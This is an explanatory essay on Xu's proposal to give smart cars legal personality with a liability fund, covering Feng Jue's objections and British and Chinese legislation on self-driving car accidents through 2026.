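*论智能汽车侵权责任立法* ("On Legislation for Smart Car Tort Liability"), published in the journal 法学 (2019, issue 4), considers who pays when a self-driving car hurts someone. It applies instrumental personality, meaning legal personality as a means to human ends. Xu preferred the term "smart car" (智能汽车) to "driverless car" because all such cars still needed a driver at the time.

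### Where driver fault and product liability fall short

Suppose a smart car is driving itself while the person in the driver's seat reads messages, as the maker's instructions allow. The smart car changes lanes and hits another car, causing the other driver 500,000 yuan in losses. Under article 76 of the Road Traffic Safety Law, the smart car's compulsory insurance pays first, up to a limit. In a collision between two motor vehicles, whoever was at fault owes the rest. But the person reading messages may not have been at fault, and the car itself cannot be held liable.

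An injured cyclist would be better off, because article 76 makes the motor vehicle's side compensate a cyclist who was not to blame, whether or not the driver was at fault. The gap in the rules on drivers therefore mainly affects collisions between vehicles.

The injured driver could also sue the maker. Article 1202 of the Civil Code makes producers liable for damage from defective products even if they were careful, but the victim has to show a defect. Xu quotes John Villasenor, a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, who thinks this framework can be applied successfully to self-driving cars, as it has been to other technology. Xu cites Yang Lixin, a Chinese civil lawyer, for the same view.

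Other works in Xu's notes suggest why Xu wanted something more. One, by Harry Surden and Mary-Anne Williams, is about how opaque and hard to predict self-driving cars are. Another is a report by the American road safety agency, which investigated Tesla's Autopilot after a fatal crash in 2016 and found no defect. A system that learns from data can make a rare mistake even though nobody can identify a faulty part or line of code. Chinese law also excuses a maker if science could not have detected the defect when the product went on sale. So an accident can happen without a careless driver or a provable defect.

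John Frank Weaver (2019), an American lawyer, defines this gap more precisely in *人工智能机器人的法律责任*. He would hold an AI system itself liable for harm only if its human supervisor was not at fault, nobody else who dealt with the system caused the harm, and the product had no defect. Insurance or a reserve fund would pay the compensation. In every other case, the victim already has a person or company to sue.

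### The fund

Feng Jue criticizes Xu's scheme in *自動走行車による事故の責任分担時の財産基礎* ("The Property Basis for Allocating Liability in Self-Driving Car Accidents"), a paper for a Sino-Japanese symposium. In Feng Jue's summary, the maker, the developer and the driver would set up a fund for smart cars, and the law would recognize the car's instrumental personality, with the fund as its liability assets. The Japanese text calls the fund "venture capital". This is probably a mistranslation of 风险基金 ("risk fund"), because the usual Chinese term for venture capital also contains the word for risk, and the fund is meant to compensate accident victims.

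After the crash on the ring road, the injured driver would claim compensation from the smart car, and the fund would pay. Presumably the victim would not have to prove that the human was careless or the car defective, because then the scheme would not help in cases that existing law does not cover.

How well this would work depends partly on whether the contributors are liable for more than they have paid into the fund, a detail missing from the summary. If they are, the victim is protected, but a claim against the car adds little to a claim against them. Otherwise, the fund works like a company's capital, and the victim bears any loss it cannot cover.

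The second result would be awkward for Xu because the 2019 article cites work by Fang Shaokun and Zhang Xuxin when discussing who can be a civil subject. According to Feng Jue, Fang and Zhang require at a minimum that recognising a new subject should not harm the interests of any particular group, and accident victims are such a group.

### One fund per car

Feng Jue interprets the scheme as a separate fund for each car. Suppose 1,000 cars each have a fund of 10,000 yuan, and one car causes a loss of 500,000 yuan. Its fund pays 10,000 and the victim goes without the other 490,000, although the remaining 999 funds still hold 9.99 million. If the owners had put the same money into a common pool of 10 million, the pool would have paid the whole loss and kept 9.5 million. To guarantee 500,000 for every car, separate funds would need 500 million yuan.

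Companies, which Xu uses as his model for robot personality, also have separate assets. But Feng Jue points out that people normally answer for their debts with everything they own, so the law needs a reason to set some property apart. With companies, the reason is that many investors can quickly combine their money in one business. Creditors lose access to the investors' other property, but society gains from the business this makes possible. A fund for each car instead splits up money that could have been kept together.

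The law gives less protection to separate assets that only limit liability. Feng Jue gives the example of one-person companies, which courts sometimes refuse to treat as separate from their owners. In China, the sole shareholder is liable for such a company's debts unless the shareholder can prove that the company's property is separate from their own. A car's fund looks more like a one-person company than a company with thousands of investors.

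Feng Jue also objects that the money would sit idle, since it could be used only to pay damages. Regulators also make banks hold reserves, which leaves less money in the market, but they accept this because it keeps the financial system stable. This objection seems weaker than the others, because fund managers could buy bonds, as insurers do, and a common pool also has to keep reserves. The waste comes mostly from the much larger total that separate funds would need.

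Insurance needs less money because accidents are more predictable across many cars. If 1,000 cars cause about two losses of 500,000 yuan each per year, the expected annual cost is 1 million yuan, or 1,000 yuan per car before the insurer's expenses. Each owner pays a tenth of what the separate fund would have required, and in a normal year every victim receives full compensation.

### The Roman comparison

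Some supporters of robot liability look to Roman law for a precedent. A Roman father or master could let a son or slave manage some property, called the peculium, and trade with it. If the business failed, the father or master owed its creditors only up to the value of the peculium. Ugo Pagallo, an Italian legal philosopher, has discussed a digital peculium for robots, and a smart car with its own fund would be one application.

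Feng Jue replies that the son or slave was a human being who could reason and bargain, so the law was recognising an ability that already existed. The peculium was also working capital that could grow through trade, whereas a car's fund would mostly be held in reserve for claims.

Feng Jue argues that this second point applies even to a robotaxi, which earns fares. If 1,000 taxis were separate businesses, each would need its own accounts and contracts, so it would be cheaper for one existing company to run them all.

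Feng Jue does not rely only on the argument from human reason, and accepts that conditions meant for human beings do not belong in a debate about instrumental personality. Feng proposes asking whether the benefits exceed the costs. This test is fair to Xu because Xu's own argument rests on usefulness.

### A common fund and the makers' incentives

Xu could avoid much of this criticism by proposing one fund for all smart cars. But that would invite Feng Jie's objection that the fund, not the machine, would be the legal person.

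Feng Jue also doubts common funds, at least where they replace liability. Some American scholars wanted to copy the national vaccine fund, which Congress created after lawsuits drove manufacturers to stop production. A tax on each dose, 75 cents for every disease it protects against, pays for the fund. Its costs are predictable because serious reactions are rare and spread fairly evenly over time and place. But self-driving cars share software and networks, so a cyberattack or a loss of signal could disable many of them in one area at once. Feng Jue therefore expects a common fund to have too much money most of the time and too little after such an event.

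The pool of 10 million yuan in the example could pay for twenty losses of 500,000 yuan. If a faulty update caused thirty such crashes in a day, the losses would total 15 million. An insurer covering only these 1,000 cars would face the same shortfall, though it could buy reinsurance (insurance for insurers). Under the rule Feng Jue prefers, the maker is liable with all its assets, so the company that issued the update would pay the missing 5 million.

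American nuclear law deals with large accidents in three stages. The plant's insurance pays first, then a fund shared by the operators, and Congress decides about anything beyond that. Feng Jue thinks this would be hard to apply to cars, because a reactor runs in a closed system while a car meets conditions that its designers did not foresee. Both the nuclear and the vaccine schemes depend on strict regulators who keep accidents rare.

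Feng Jue's most serious objection is that replacing liability too early would weaken the pressure on makers to improve their cars. Suppose a software fix costs 2 million yuan and would prevent ten crashes that each cause 500,000 yuan in harm. A maker that is liable for the full 5 million saves money by making the fix. If it only has to refill ten funds of 10,000 yuan, the fix saves it at most 100,000, so letting the crashes happen is cheaper. Charging makers with bad records more would help, but the incentive would still be too small whenever the harm exceeded the fund.

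Full liability may also slow the technology down. Feng Jue regards this as a minor loss compared with a shortage of vaccines. This comparison is less convincing if self-driving cars turn out to be much safer than human drivers, because every year of delay would then lead to more deaths.

Feng Jue would let makers insure themselves or set up a joint fund, but only to manage their own money. Neither would reduce what they owe to victims.

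### Would compulsory insurance close the gap?

Xu's 2019 article cites a British insurer's 2016 policy for driverless cars and Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, so he had insurance in view. *自动驾驶汽车侵权责任问题研究* (2019) proposes a similar scheme that combines insurance with legal personality. For a privately used car, the insurer pays first. If the insurance is not enough, the police decide how far the car was responsible as "driver", and its own property covers that share. Claims against the designer, maker, seller or user can follow. For public transport, the industry pays through a common fund. Shi Guanbin compares compulsory insurance money to a company's registered capital.

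The amount of insurance matters more than legal personality. Ordinary compulsory car insurance in China now pays at most 200,000 yuan per accident. In the ring road crash, that would leave 300,000 of the 500,000 yuan loss uncovered, and a fund of 10,000 would reduce the gap only to 290,000. The business news outlet Yicai reports in *自动驾驶首次被写入法律* (2026) that the national pilot rules of 2023 require at least 5 million yuan of liability insurance for cars in the trials. That would cover the whole loss without using the fund. The fund would be needed only for losses above 5 million, where another 10,000 would make almost no difference.

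So enough insurance would close the gap, but it would also leave the fund with very little to do.

Legal personality could still be useful because liability insurance normally pays only if the insured person is liable. In Weaver's case, with no careless human and no defect, an insurer might refuse to pay because nobody is liable. If the car were a civil subject and liable for the harm, the insurer would lose that defence. This may be the best argument for Xu's scheme, but a legislature could get the same result by making the insurer, the owner or the maker liable without proof of fault or defect. Zhang Jiaji, Tie Yiran and Zhou Xin (2025) deny that today's "weak" AI can be a legal subject, and would base liability for self-driving cars on compulsory insurance taken out by producers.

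Xu is not known to have replied to Feng Jue, though the 2019 article cites a 2018 paper by Feng Jue on the same subject.

### What lawmakers chose

Britain's 2018 Act makes the insurer directly liable when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. If the ring-road crash had happened in Britain, the injured driver could have claimed from the smart car's insurer without proving human error or a defect. The insurer could then have recovered the money from whoever was responsible, such as the maker. A few vehicles, such as some owned by public bodies, are exempt from compulsory insurance, so their owners pay instead.

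The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 keeps the insurer's liability and requires a company to take responsibility for how an authorised car drives itself. While the car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat is generally immune from prosecution for how it drives. Neither Act gives the vehicle legal personality, but the British rules still give victims the main thing they could want from Xu's scheme, a defendant who is easy to find and able to pay.

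China has no equivalent national statute yet. Yicai reported in August that the pilot rules make the organisation using the cars in a trial mainly liable for accidents. In December 2025 the industry ministry approved the first two models that can drive themselves under limited conditions, for trials in parts of Beijing and Chongqing. Outside the trials, courts have to rely on article 76 and the law on defective products.

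Cities have made their own rules. Shenzhen adopted the Regulations on the Administration of Intelligent Connected Vehicles in June 2022. If the car has a driver, the driver pays for accidents the car is responsible for. If a fully self-driving car has no driver, its owner or manager pays. Whoever pays can recover the money from the maker or seller if a defect caused the accident. These rules may have changed, because a June 2026 report, *细化责任扩大开放,深圳立法为自动驾驶“铺路”*, describes further Shenzhen legislation to refine them.

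Changsha, where Xu works, has had a regulation on self-driving cars since 1 April 2026. The Changsha Evening News reports in *湘江潮涌 法治兴城* (2026) that the city has a trial fleet of around a thousand connected vehicles and more than 1,100 kilometres of test roads. City officials explain in *关于《长沙市自动驾驶汽车发展条例》相关问题的解读* (2026) that the police deal with the driver or safety operator if that person causes a traffic violation, and with the "relevant entities" behind the car if the driving system causes it. One official says the regulation also settles liability for accidents, but no one in the interview explains who pays the damages. A city could not make cars civil subjects, because Chinese law reserves the basic institutions of civil law for national legislation.

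The revised Road Traffic Safety Law may provide a national answer. The draft went to the standing committee of the National People's Congress for a first reading on 25 August 2026. An Limin (安丽敏, 2026) explains in Caixin's *道交法修订草案新增专章规定* that it then needed public consultation, further readings and the votes of more than half of the committee's members.

Under article 97 of the draft, the maker or importer is responsible for traffic violations that happen while the automated system is on. A company that thinks the system had nothing to do with the violation has to prove it. According to the unofficial *Page-Aligned Guide to Automated-Driving Provisions*, article 98 lets the police retrieve a car's data after a crash and requires others to cooperate. These rules address the opacity that Xu's sources discuss by placing the burden of proof on the company, which knows the system, and giving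 the police access to the data. If victims could use the same data in court, they would have less need for a new defendant.

But article 97 covers violations and their penalties. Zheng Fei, a professor at China University of Political Science and Law, told Yicai in *自动驾驶将正式入法* (2026) that civil damages, product liability and criminal liability still need detailed rules. Zhang Li, a vice-dean of the university's law school, thinks it may be too early to put civil liability into this law, because legislators would have to add liable parties besides the human driver. Zhang's examples are makers, service operators and system developers, and do not include the car itself.

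The draft also requires compulsory accident insurance for self-driving cars, on terms the State Council would set. Zheng expects owners' ordinary car insurance to develop alongside product liability insurance for makers, but says the market still lacks mature insurance products and leaves gaps in cover. If the State Council kept the present limit of 200,000 yuan, the victim on the ring road would still have to recover the other 300,000 yuan elsewhere.

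Zheng identifies another gap in the draft, which does not say how long a human takeover from the system may take or what the human has to do. A danger may develop while the car is driving itself and lead to a crash seconds after the human has taken the wheel. Giving the car legal personality would not solve this, because a court would still have to divide the loss between the car and the person who took over.
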